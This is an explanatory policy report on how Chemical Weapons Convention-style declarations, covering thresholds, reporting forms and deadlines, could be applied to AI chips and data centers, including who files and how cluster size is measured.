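# Mandatory declarations of AI computing by data-center operators and cloud providers, on the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention

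## What a declaration is and how it might apply to AI computing

In arms control, a declaration is a formal report of weapons, materials, facilities or activities that a state must make at set times under a treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, much of the information comes from private companies, which report to their governments each year on what they make and where. Some AI governance researchers have suggested a similar system for computing power. The owners and users of the largest data centers would report their chips, and perhaps the AI models they build with them, to their governments, which would pass the information to an international body able to check it. No treaty currently requires such reports.

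### What declarations do in an arms-control agreement

Inspectors cannot search a whole country, so a declaration gives them a baseline by recording what the state has and where. Inspectors, rival governments and outside analysts can then compare that record with whatever else they know. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses declarations to check that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. Each facility counts and measures its nuclear material and submits an itemized list by type, quantity, form and location, with any changes since the last report. IAEA analysts use the list in a calculation meant to show whether all the declared material is still there. They also compare it with what inspectors found on site and with open sources such as news reports and scientific papers. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines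 24 of the agency's tools individually and concludes that this cross-checking is what makes the system work.

Inspectors check a declaration for correctness (whether each entry is true) and completeness (whether anything is missing). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses both terms for what the IAEA verifies. Correctness is easier to check, because an inspector can visit the declared address and count what is there. To check completeness, inspectors must look for undeclared sites, relying on satellite images, trade records, intelligence or information from insiders.

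A duty to declare also changes what an accuser has to prove. If a treaty obliges a state to list every site of a certain kind, a false or missing entry is itself a breach. The accuser has to show that a hidden site existed and belonged on the list, but not what the state meant to do there. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case in Iran. In 2002 an opposition group exposed secret nuclear work, IAEA inspectors followed up and found Iran in violation of its obligations, and the agency reported the case to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions.

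Declarations are worth much less if nobody checks them. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no formal verification, although its members have been obliged since 1987 to file yearly reports on laboratories, biodefence programs and vaccine plants. The Soviet Union was a member but ran a covert weapons program from 1973 to 1991, with more than 50,000 staff. Other governments learned its scope from two defectors. Wasil and colleagues attribute the failure to self-reporting without verification.

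An attempt to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention ended in 2001, when the United States rejected the proposed protocol. The American ambassador objected that a cheat could still hide significant work in "legitimately undeclared facilities", places the rules did not require anyone to list. The US pharmaceutical industry had lobbied against a protocol because it feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Both objections also apply to AI computing, because any declaration system with a minimum size leaves some sites off the list, and AI developers guard their methods at least as closely as drug makers do.

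The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and 193 states belong to it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague administers it, with a staff body called the Technical Secretariat. Many of the relevant chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, so the convention sorts them into lists by risk and requires data on the companies that handle them above set quantities. A company reports to its country's National Authority, an office that every member state must set up. The National Authority combines these reports into the state's declaration and sends it to the OPCW, whose inspectors can then visit declared sites. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a short-notice "challenge inspection". No state had done so by 2021, according to a count cited in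 *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

### Chips, operations and weights

Developers build and run AI models on AI chips, processors such as Nvidia's H100 that do a very large number of arithmetic operations at once. The chips sit in data centers, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. The most advanced models need thousands of such chips. Since many sites mix several kinds of chip, analysts convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined computing speed.

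FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. FLOP counts arithmetic operations and is used to measure the size of a training run, while FLOP/s is the number of operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or data center. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives typical figures from regulatory proposals of 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster of chips. At full speed, a 10^20 FLOP/s cluster would need 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to perform 10^25 operations. At half its rated speed, which Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, it would need about 56 hours. A list of a site's chips therefore limits how much training the site can have done in a given period, which makes it possible to check a declared training run against declared hardware.

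Training is the computation that produces a model or substantially changes it. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves; a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the weights without changing them. The chips in today's big data centers can do either job, so a chip count alone does not show whether a site is training models or running them. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley professors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday explain a plan they published in October 2026 with more than twenty colleagues. For perhaps ten years, chipmakers would produce inference-only chips instead of chips that can train new models.

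### Owner, operator, cloud provider, tenant

Several firms may share one data center. In a hypothetical example, a property investor owns the building. A data-center company operates it, which means it keeps the power and cooling going and controls who enters. A cloud provider has installed 50,000 AI chips there and rents them out. An AI developer, the tenant, has rented all of them for six months to train a model.

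Each of these firms holds a different part of the information a declaration would need. The investor has the lease, the operator has the electricity readings, and the cloud provider has the number of chips and the name of the customer who pays for them. Only the tenant knows for certain what it trained. Elsewhere a single company fills all four roles, so no other firm has records to compare with its own.

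The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a scheme that uses this split. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the computing provider would verify the notification before granting access to the chips. Two firms with different interests would then vouch for the same training run. This check is missing when a developer trains on its own hardware, because there is no separate provider. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the same difficulty with using the Financial Action Task Force as a model for AI. The task force's members adopt common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance. Those rules work through banks, but computing on a firm's own premises passes through no intermediary.

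### How well the chemical comparison fits

One argument for the comparison is that the chemical and computing industries are alike. Both are mostly civilian and have some potential for catastrophic misuse, and in both a government that wants oversight must work through private companies without shutting them down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also reports that other researchers have compared chips to precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, because chips are an ingredient of dangerous AI and an ingredient is often easier to control than the finished product.

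Large sites matter most, too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the features that make computing suitable for monitoring: advanced AI requires it, large installations are detectable, engineers can measure it, governments can restrict access to it, and few companies have much of it. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would also limit inspections to the largest clusters, but for political reasons, since states have often resisted on-site inspections and companies fear exposing their trade secrets.

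It is unclear how long the largest sites will matter most. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of capability, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately plan for a bad case in which developers can spread one training run over many distant data centers with little loss, so rules must cover small sites as well as large ones. The agreement's purpose matters as much as the technology. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt the development of superintelligence, would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. That limit would affect owners of as little as half a million dollars' worth of equipment, a far larger group than the owners of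 the "few large sites" in the analogy. The comparison with large chemical plants seems much better suited to a more modest agreement that only aims to make the biggest projects visible.

The main weakness of the chemical weapons analogy is that computing is general-purpose. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, contrast sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, with a cluster of chips, which can train both medical models and cyberweapons. The contrast is slightly overstated, because the CWC's industry declarations are meant for chemicals that do have civilian uses. Still, an inspector can infer more from a declared chemical than from a declared chip. The name of a chemical narrows down what a factory could make from it, and the quantity limits how much, whereas a chip's model number does little to narrow down what the chip could be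 used for.

Copying is probably the harder problem. When one country exports a chemical to another, the two countries' figures should match, and a shortfall calls for an explanation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that anyone who gains access to a model's weights can copy and share them without the physical constraints that apply to nuclear material. The original file stays where it was, so no inventory shows a shortfall. Comparing declarations should therefore work much better for chips, which somebody has to ship, house and power, than for the models trained on them.

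Andersson Sundén and colleagues add two practical worries. The CWC's 1997 procedures still largely work in 2026 because chemical weapons have hardly changed, but AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Inspectors at the OPCW and the IAEA earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. The pay gap would matter most for judging what a model can do, which takes scarcer skills than counting chips and comparing records.

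### Proposals so far, and the politics of 2026

Most existing proposals borrow from arms control for aims beyond reporting. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, cite the CWC and the OPCW among their models for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organization built like the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry. It would rely first on continuous data about electricity, chip exports and cloud use, and send inspectors when something looked odd. They base this on a database of 33 arms-control treaties, in which bilateral agreements almost always have the parties inspect each other, while multilateral ones use an institution's inspectors about ten times as often. Krawec's proposal is the closest to a CWC declaration. Developers or data-center operators would file a confidential "Hardware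 Inventory Report" listing chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling. She rates its feasibility as low for now, since no international body has the power to demand it.

There is still a reasonable argument for starting with reports. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also expects on-chip verification to take years. It would begin with simpler means, including self-reporting, but warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, a 2023 study of the nuclear record, recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly if the political will appears.

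That will is hard to judge at the end of 2026. In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but the channel was not yet operational in mid-November (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards described an AI agreement that concerns human involvement in military decisions and does not involve reporting computing power (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military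 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Within days OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits on AI development (Business Standard, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*), and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined how the two countries could turn AI commitments into concrete claims that each can check.

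## How chemical companies and states declare under the Convention

The CWC has working thresholds, forms and deadlines that anyone designing a similar system for computing can copy or reject. The main guide for governments is the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013*, revised in January 2022. It contains the treaty's requirements and the decisions member states have taken since, but it is not binding.

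### The four groups of chemicals

The treaty calls its three lists of chemicals "schedules". Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons, or easily could be, and have few peaceful uses. A state may not make more than one tonne of them a year, and the few plants that handle them file separate forms under stricter rules.

Most Schedule 2 chemicals can be used to make weapons but also have commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a precursor of mustard gas and an ingredient of water-based inks, according to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*. The schedule has three classes, 2A*, 2A and 2B, with different thresholds. Schedule 3 chemicals are common in industry. Armies have used phosgene as a weapon, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. Triethanolamine, a precursor of nitrogen mustard gas, is in many shampoos.

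The fourth group, "discrete organic chemicals", has no list. It covers nearly every carbon compound that a chemist can identify by name, apart from polymers and a few simple substances such as carbon dioxide. The treaty calls the sites that make them "other chemical production facilities". Most of their products have nothing to do with weapons, and the likely reason for declaring the sites is that similar equipment could make more dangerous chemicals. These sites are a closer parallel to data centers than the scheduled chemicals are, because a data center would also concern a government for what it could be used to do.

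### Testing quantities against the thresholds

A company starts with its yearly totals. For Schedule 2 chemicals, it counts the amounts it produced, processed or consumed. Producing a chemical means forming it in a reaction, processing means a physical step such as purifying or diluting it, and consuming means converting it into another chemical. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals, only production counts. A pesticide company that buys its active ingredients and blends them has therefore produced nothing under the treaty's definition, although some such companies have declared themselves by mistake.

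The table gives the quantity a site must exceed in a year. The inspection thresholds come from *Thresholds*, a page by India's National Authority (NACWC).

| Category | What counts | Declaration threshold | Inspection threshold | Exempt mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A* | Production, processing, consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg | 1% or less; also 1–10% if the year's quantity is under 10 kg |
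| Schedule 2A | Production, processing, consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 1% or less; also 1–10% if the year's quantity is under 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | Production, processing, consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 30% or less |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 30% or less |
| Other organic chemicals, total for the site | Production by synthesis | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | None |
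| A single organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Production by synthesis | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | None |

The inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals but less than seven times for Schedule 3, although NACWC describes the ratio as generally ten. For the total of other organic chemicals, the two thresholds are the same, so a site that exceeds 200 tonnes must be declared and can be inspected.

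Only the chemical itself counts toward a threshold, so a site that consumed 12 tonnes of a 65% solution declares 7.80 tonnes. The exemptions in the last column exclude weak mixtures altogether. Member states agreed on the 30% limit in May 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. They were still discussing the limit for classes 2A and 2A* when the OPCW's *Industrial Declarations* (2008) came out, and decided it only in December 2009. Each yearly declaration still includes a table in which the state enters the concentration limits it applies. A twelve-year delay in setting limits would do more damage in AI because the technology changes so fast.

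The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) apply the reporting threshold to the combined output of all the plants on a site. If three plants on one site make 50, 30 and 45 kg of a 2A chemical, the total is 125 kg and the company must report all three. If they make 20, 25 and 15 kg, it reports none. The treaty refers to sites with one or more plants above the threshold, which could also support counting each plant separately, and the company would then not have to report the first site. The owner of a data-center campus with several buildings would have the same reason to prefer separate counts, since they could keep the campus from being reported.

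The years that count toward the threshold also depend on the type of chemical. A Schedule 2 site must declare if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to exceed it in the next one. For Schedule 3, the previous year and the next count, and for other organic chemicals only the previous year does. The three-year rule makes it harder for a Schedule 2 site to avoid declaration by briefly cutting output. When such a site stops, the state files nil declarations for it until the three years have passed.

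### From the company to the National Authority

The treaty lets each state decide how to collect the data. In the United Kingdom, the National Authority serves a company with a legal notice under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. The company must complete an online form by the date in the notice. Missing the date without a reasonable excuse is a criminal offence, and so is knowingly giving false information. The National Authority fills in much of the form beforehand, including the names and addresses of sites, and the company corrects whatever has changed.

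The British form has five parts. Part A covers the site, Part B each plant on it and Part C each chemical. Parts D and E cover the company's sources of the chemical and its customers. On the OPCW's form, a state indicates only whether a domestic buyer was another industrial company, a trader or something else. The British government therefore holds commercial details that it does not send to the OPCW. Under a computing regime, national governments could likewise keep customers' names and send only categories abroad.

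National Authorities also need data from companies below the thresholds, because the state has to declare national totals. Suppose twelve traders each import 100 kg of a Schedule 2B chemical. Each is well below one tonne, but the state must declare the 1.2 tonnes they import together. According to NACWC's *Declarations*, Indian law covers this case by requiring reports from sites below the thresholds and from importers and exporters that manufacture nothing. Britain registers companies below the threshold separately and collects basic data on quantities from them.

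The National Authority can send its declaration through an electronic system that the OPCW released in February 2020. It can also declare on paper, and if it submits both versions and they differ, the paper one prevails. Companies can use the same electronic system to report to their National Authority.

### What a plant-site declaration contains

The state's declaration consists mainly of a plant-site declaration, which describes individual sites, and aggregate national data, which are totals for the country. The amount of detail about a site depends on the site's category.

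| Information | Schedule 2 site | Schedule 3 site | Other organic chemical site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Site code, name, owner or operator, address, location | Same | Same |
| Plants | Each declared plant, with its building and main products | Same | Approximate number of plants |
| Past quantities | Exact amounts produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported | Range for production | Range for total production |
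| Production capacity | Yes, for each Schedule 2 chemical the plant makes | No | No |
| Use of the chemical | Product types, export destinations, kind of domestic buyer | Used at once, stored for use on site, or sent elsewhere | Main product groups only |
| Plans for next year | Exact amounts and periods | Range and purpose | None |

For Schedule 2, the state also reports whether each plant is dedicated to the declared chemical or makes other things too. A site with chemicals from more than one schedule appears in every relevant part of the declaration. The OPCW recommends that each site keep a permanent code, even when the owner changes, so that staff can track the site from year to year. The OPCW shares some of the fields with other member states, and the declaring state marks how confidential each field is.

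The capacity entry is the closest equivalent on these forms to a chip count. It states how much of a chemical the plant could make in a year, based on a test run or, if there was none, on the plant's design. If the plant makes several chemicals in turn, the company calculates the capacity for each as though the plant made nothing else all year. This gives an upper limit to compare with the quantity actually produced.

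Schedule 3 sites do not have to give exact quantities. The state enters one of five codes:

- B21: more than 30 and up to 200 tonnes
- B22: more than 200 and up to 1,000 tonnes
- B23: more than 1,000 and up to 10,000 tonnes
- B24: more than 10,000 and up to 100,000 tonnes
- B25: more than 100,000 tonnes

For other organic chemical sites, the state reports total output using one of three codes, for under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or over 10,000 tonnes. For chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, it reports how many plants fall into each of four output ranges, starting at 30 to 200 tonnes.

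These ranges conceal a lot about a company's business, since a site in code B23 could be making 1,500 tonnes or 9,500. But the designers put a boundary at 200 tonnes, where inspections begin, so if a site makes only one Schedule 3 chemical, the OPCW can tell from the code alone whether it can send inspectors. The same approach could work for data centers if the boundaries fall on the thresholds that matter.

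### What the national totals contain

In its aggregate national data, a state reports how much of each Schedule 2 chemical the country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the previous year. For each Schedule 3 chemical, it reports production, imports and exports. For both schedules, it breaks down imports and exports by partner country. The data do not name companies or sites or list individual shipments. States report no national totals for other organic chemicals.

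Since 2002 the declaration thresholds have also applied to most of these totals, so a few grams imported for research do not have to be reported. A state leaves an entry blank if its national total for that activity is not over the threshold. If the total is over the threshold but trade with one partner is not, the state may enter "less than the threshold" for that partner. For example, a country that exports more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in total, but only 25 tonnes to one neighbor, can enter "<30" for that neighbor. When the OPCW revised its handbook in 2022, there were still no rules for national totals of Schedule 3 production.

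Member states did not agree on what "import" and "export" mean until 2008, when they adopted voluntary guidelines. Under these, both words refer to physical movement across a border, regardless of who owns the goods. The importing state names the country that dispatched the chemical, even if another country produced it, and neither state names countries that the shipment only passed through. Without a common rule, the two governments can report the same shipment differently, which is one cause of transfer discrepancies.

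Exact national totals can reveal the company figures that ranges are meant to hide. If a country has only one producer of a Schedule 3 chemical, the national production total is that company's output. This problem is likely to be worse for computing, since many countries may have just one or two large AI operators.

### The calendar

A state that joins the treaty has 30 days to make its initial declaration, which for Schedule 2 sites covers each of the previous three calendar years. After that, it has two deadlines every year. The declaration of past activities is due within 90 days of the end of the year (around 31 March) and includes site data and national totals. The declaration of anticipated activities is due at least 60 days before the year begins (by about 2 November). It covers Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites but has no national totals.

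A state must declare any activities it adds to its plans at least five days before they start. These include a new plant, a new chemical and any increase in the planned quantity of a Schedule 2 chemical. The state must also report Schedule 2 work that falls outside the periods it declared, which should be accurate to within about three months. An increase in the quantity of a Schedule 3 chemical must be declared only if it moves the site into a higher range. The state doesn't have to report a reduction in planned output, presumably because the OPCW mainly needs warning of activity it doesn't know about. States often declare additional activities late.

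For other organic chemical sites, states submit only a yearly update, with no forecast. A site that starts production in January 2027 need not appear in a declaration until the end of March 2028, almost 15 months later. That delay may be acceptable for a chemical factory, but a developer could build a cluster, train a model on it and move on to the next one in that time. An AI regime modeled on this category would therefore mostly report work that had already finished. The Schedule 2 combination of a forecast, a short-notice update and a report afterwards seems a better starting point.

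If a state's yearly update leaves out an organic chemical site already on its list, the OPCW assumes that the site is still operating as before. Some National Authorities believed that leaving a site out would remove it from the list. Since 2008 the OPCW has encouraged states to replace the whole list every year, and they now replace the entries for an average of 99% of these sites.

### One plant, two declarations

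In a hypothetical example, a plant in country A makes 4 tonnes of a Schedule 2B chemical in 2027. It exports 3 tonnes directly to a customer in country B and sells the rest to a domestic textile company, which uses it up. Nobody else in country A handles the chemical, and all of it is undiluted.

By early November 2026, country A tells the OPCW that the site expects to make 4 tonnes and in which months. Production is over the declaration threshold of 1 tonne, so the company reports to its National Authority after the end of 2027. The textile company's site is not declarable because it used exactly 1 tonne, and the rule applies only to larger quantities. By the end of March 2028, country A sends the OPCW two sets of figures.

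| Entry for 2027 | Plant-site declaration | Aggregate national data |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 4.00 tonnes | 4.00 tonnes |
| Processed | 0 | Blank |
| Consumed | 0 | Blank |
| Imported | 0 | Blank |
| Exported | 3.00 tonnes | 3.00 tonnes |
| Destination | Country B, without a quantity | 3.00 tonnes to country B |
| Domestic sale | "Other industry", without a quantity | No entry |
| Company and address | Yes | No |

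Once a site is over the threshold for one activity, the state must give an actual figure for all five, including zeros. In the national data, however, the state leaves blank any activity that is not over the threshold, so the textile company's tonne does not appear under consumption.

Country B should report an import of 3.00 tonnes from country A, which gives the OPCW a second record of the same shipment. If the plant had sent 2.4 tonnes to country B and 0.6 tonnes to country C, country A could enter the 0.6 tonnes as "<1". The OPCW could still work out the amount by subtracting 2.40 tonnes from the national total of 3.00. If country A had entered "<1" for two or more countries, the subtraction would give only their combined amount.

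Suppose the plant instead sells the 3 tonnes to a trading company in country A, which ships them to country B. The site then declares no exports, because only direct exports count, and the state records a sale to a trader. The national export total still includes the 3.00 tonnes if the trader reports to the National Authority. The OPCW describes the reverse case, where a site buys 10 tonnes of an imported chemical from a local dealer and correctly declares no imports. Anyone comparing a site's figures with the national totals has to account for such intermediaries, which often handle AI chips too.

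The declaration gives the OPCW a detailed description of the site, but it is not subject to routine inspection, because its 4 tonnes are below the inspection threshold of 10. The plant might be able to make 50 tonnes a year, and the state would have to declare that capacity, but the threshold applies to the quantity the site handles or plans to handle. If the company decided in June to raise the year's output to 12 tonnes, country A would have to tell the OPCW at least five days before the additional production began, and the site would then be over the inspection threshold.

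### How many sites this involves

India declared 415 facilities in 2007 and 655 in 2019, according to NACWC. Of the 655, one handled Schedule 1 chemicals, 41 handled Schedule 2 and 39 handled Schedule 3. The remaining 574, or 88%, were other organic chemical facilities. Most of the increase came early: the total had reached 582 by 2009 and stayed between 592 and 661 from 2010 on. The 40% rise from 2007 to 2009 could have come from new factories or from the National Authority finding existing ones, and the counts alone don't show which.

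States have declared thousands of plant sites worldwide, according to the OPCW. If other countries resemble India, most of these sites file only the shortest form, which gives a location, some product codes, an approximate number of plants and a range for the year's output.

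## Which data centers and operators would have to declare

A rule for AI computing has to specify which firm files the declaration, because several firms may share a data center, whereas a factory often has a single owner and operator. The rule also needs a minimum size, and computing has no obvious unit equivalent to the tonne for chemicals. The US government proposed answers to both questions in 2024.

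### The 2024 US proposal

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make companies report large AI models and computing clusters (Executive Order 14110). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent AI developers a compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September (Federal Register, 2024). Under the proposal, companies would have to report a cluster if its machines were connected by networking faster than 300 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) and could together perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A separate threshold would cover very large training runs.

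The timetable was much faster than the CWC's. Every quarter, a firm would email BIS about anything it planned for the next six months, so a notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would reply with questions, and the firm would have 30 days to answer. A firm with nothing further to report would file nil declarations for seven quarters and could then stop.

The draft rule had gaps. The executive order required companies to report each cluster's location and total computing power, but neither is among the four topics that BIS said its questions must cover. Those topics all concern models, though BIS could have added others. The order also applied to anyone who possessed a large cluster, while the proposed text refers to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of one. A firm could have argued that the rule did not cover a cluster it already had, even though BIS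 said otherwise in its explanation of the rule. The CWC avoids this problem by requiring an initial declaration of what already exists.

The proposal never became a final rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it only as proposed. President Trump repealed the executive order within days of taking office in January 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Commerce Department unveils new rules on responsible diffusion of artificial intelligence technology* (2025). But BIS's power to demand such reports came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, so a later administration could probably revive the proposal without a new law.

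### Who files

BIS put the duty to report on whoever acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster, but it did not define possession. A cloud provider that buys chips clearly possesses them, and a developer that rents all of them for six months might too. Both firms might then report the same cluster, or each might leave it to the other.

Other rules name the party by its role. The *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, a bill before the U.S. Congress (H.R. 9183 in the House), would require the firm that operates an AI data center to file yearly environmental reports. According to Mondaq, the UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators above certain capacity thresholds to notify Ofcom, the communications regulator. The EU already makes both owners and operators of data centers responsible for energy reports. Sharing the duty makes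 it less likely that nobody files, but unless the two firms agree on who will, the authorities may get two reports on one building.

A hypothetical site shows what each choice would do. An investor owns a building that a data-center company operates. The building holds 110,000 H100s, of which cloud provider A owns 60,000 and cloud provider B owns 50,000. B also rents 20,000 of A's chips and resells time on them. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so the threshold of 10^20 operations per second is about 100,000 chips. The building exceeds that threshold, but neither provider does. The table also shows a lower threshold of 10,000 chips.

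| Who files | Line of 100,000 chips | Line of 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Building's owner | One report, but the lease does not give the number of chips | Same |
| Operator | One report, if the providers tell it how many chips they have | Same |
| Owner of the chips | No report, because A has 60,000 and B has 50,000 | Two reports, with the correct total of 110,000 |
| Cloud provider | No report, because A offers 60,000 and B offers 70,000 | Two reports with a total of 130,000, which counts 20,000 chips twice |

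The data-center operator seems the best party to file the main report. Each site normally has one operator, which knows how much electricity the site uses and works in the country where the building stands, so that country's government has jurisdiction over it. But the operator may not know what is inside its customers' servers, and a cloud provider that rents space at the site may not want the operator to know.

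One solution is to split the report. The operator would declare the site and list the firms with equipment there. Each chip owner would send its own count directly to the National Authority, marked with a permanent site code like the one the OPCW recommends for chemical plants. Only owners would count chips, so rented chips would not be counted twice. The threshold would apply to the whole site, just as the British government adds up the plants at a chemical works. Providers A and B would therefore both have to report, even though neither exceeds the threshold alone. The disadvantage is that a firm with only a few dozen chips in a very large building would also have to file, so it would need a short form.

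### Linked sites and affiliated firms

An operator can also stay below a threshold by splitting its computing between buildings. Suppose a company has two 30-megawatt (MW) buildings five kilometers apart in the same utility's area. Each has its own grid connection, and a fast fiber cable joins them. Several American drafts set a threshold of 50 MW, but they differ in how they would treat this pair.

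H.R. 9183 adds together facilities on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" but doesn't define "connected". The operator would have to report the pair, which comes to 60 MW, if a fiber cable counts as a connection, but not if the word refers only to the land. A very broad reading would join most of the world's data centers through the internet. *Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts*, a discussion draft from Senator Markey's office, adds together facilities with the same owner in the same utility area, so it would cover the pair. Another bill before the U.S. Congress starts from a facility behind a single point of interconnection, where it joins the grid. Neither building would meet that test, although the bill also covers some groups of facilities.

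Markey's test is the clearest of the three, but a company could avoid it by putting each building in the name of a separate subsidiary. BIS's proposal had a similar weakness. It covered the foreign branches of American companies but did not mention their subsidiaries, as the law firm Winston & Strawn noted in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*. A company might have avoided reporting a cluster by giving it to a subsidiary incorporated abroad. The obvious remedy is to treat all firms with the same ultimate parent as one owner, which requires each declarant to say who controls it.

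For AI, the most important question is whether chips in two places can work on the same model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, published on the website If Anyone Builds It as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, counts chips together if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines exceed 25 Gbit/s in total, or if they are networked to perform workloads together. The last condition would cover chips that a developer used together for training over a deliberately slow link. The draft also forbids splitting up a cluster to escape the rule or moving chips from site to site to defeat monitoring.

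### Four ways to measure size

Chips are easy to count, because an inspector can walk along the racks and the owner should have invoices. But a limit expressed in one model of chip soon becomes looser or tighter than intended. An American draft export rule, withdrawn in March 2026, set a tier at 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments*. The GB300 is newer and faster than the H100, so 1,000 GB300s provide much more computing than 1,000 H100s.

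Measuring capacity in FLOP/s solves that problem because it accounts for differences in chip speed. The total can be calculated without a test by multiplying the number of chips of each type by their rated speed and adding the results. However, a chip has several rated speeds because it works faster on less precise numbers. Manufacturers may also quote a higher speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. BIS excluded sparsity but did not specify which numerical precision to use.

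That omission could have doubled or halved the threshold. The draft treaty rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so it would take about 101,000 chips to reach 10^20 operations per second. According to the commentary on If Anyone Builds It, 16 H100s running at half speed with 8-bit numbers would need 7.3 days for 10^22 operations. That implies about 1,980 trillion operations per second per chip at full speed, which lowers the threshold to about 50,500 chips. A firm with 60,000 H100s would therefore exceed the threshold only if speed were measured with 8-bit numbers. The draft treaty avoids this problem by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits, which gives 15,840 for an H100 in either format.

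Network speed determines which machines belong to the same cluster. BIS's wording was "transitively connected", which means that if one machine is linked to a second and the second to a third, all three count together. An owner can easily exploit this rule. Two halls with 60,000 H100s each, joined by a 250 Gbit/s link, would be two clusters below BIS's threshold. Under the draft treaty's 25 Gbit/s test, they would be one cluster of 120,000. An inspector would find it harder to check a link than to count racks, and the owner could install a faster link after the visit. Slow links would also matter less in the bad case that Harack and colleagues plan for, because developers could train across distant sites with little loss.

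Electrical power is the hardest of the four to hide, since a utility usually meters it and a large site needs substations and cooling equipment. Operators can also measure it without knowing what customers have in their racks. But a power figure includes ordinary servers, cooling and lighting. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A 50 MW threshold based on power alone would cover many of them. H.R. 9183 avoids this by covering only sites that house equipment for AI. It also counts a site if either its rated capacity or its peak load is above 50 MW, so an operator cannot avoid declaring a large site by keeping its load low.

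As chips become more efficient, a 50 MW site can do more computing, so a fixed power limit leaves more and more computing undeclared. A fixed FLOP/s limit instead covers smaller sites and more firms each year. The best arrangement is probably to use power to decide which operators must check, and FLOP/s, at a stated precision, to decide which sites must declare.

### The lines compared

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW, or 1 kilowatt (kW) per chip. The table uses this per-chip figure and the draft treaty's figure of 990 trillion operations per second. The status column is current as of the end of November 2026.

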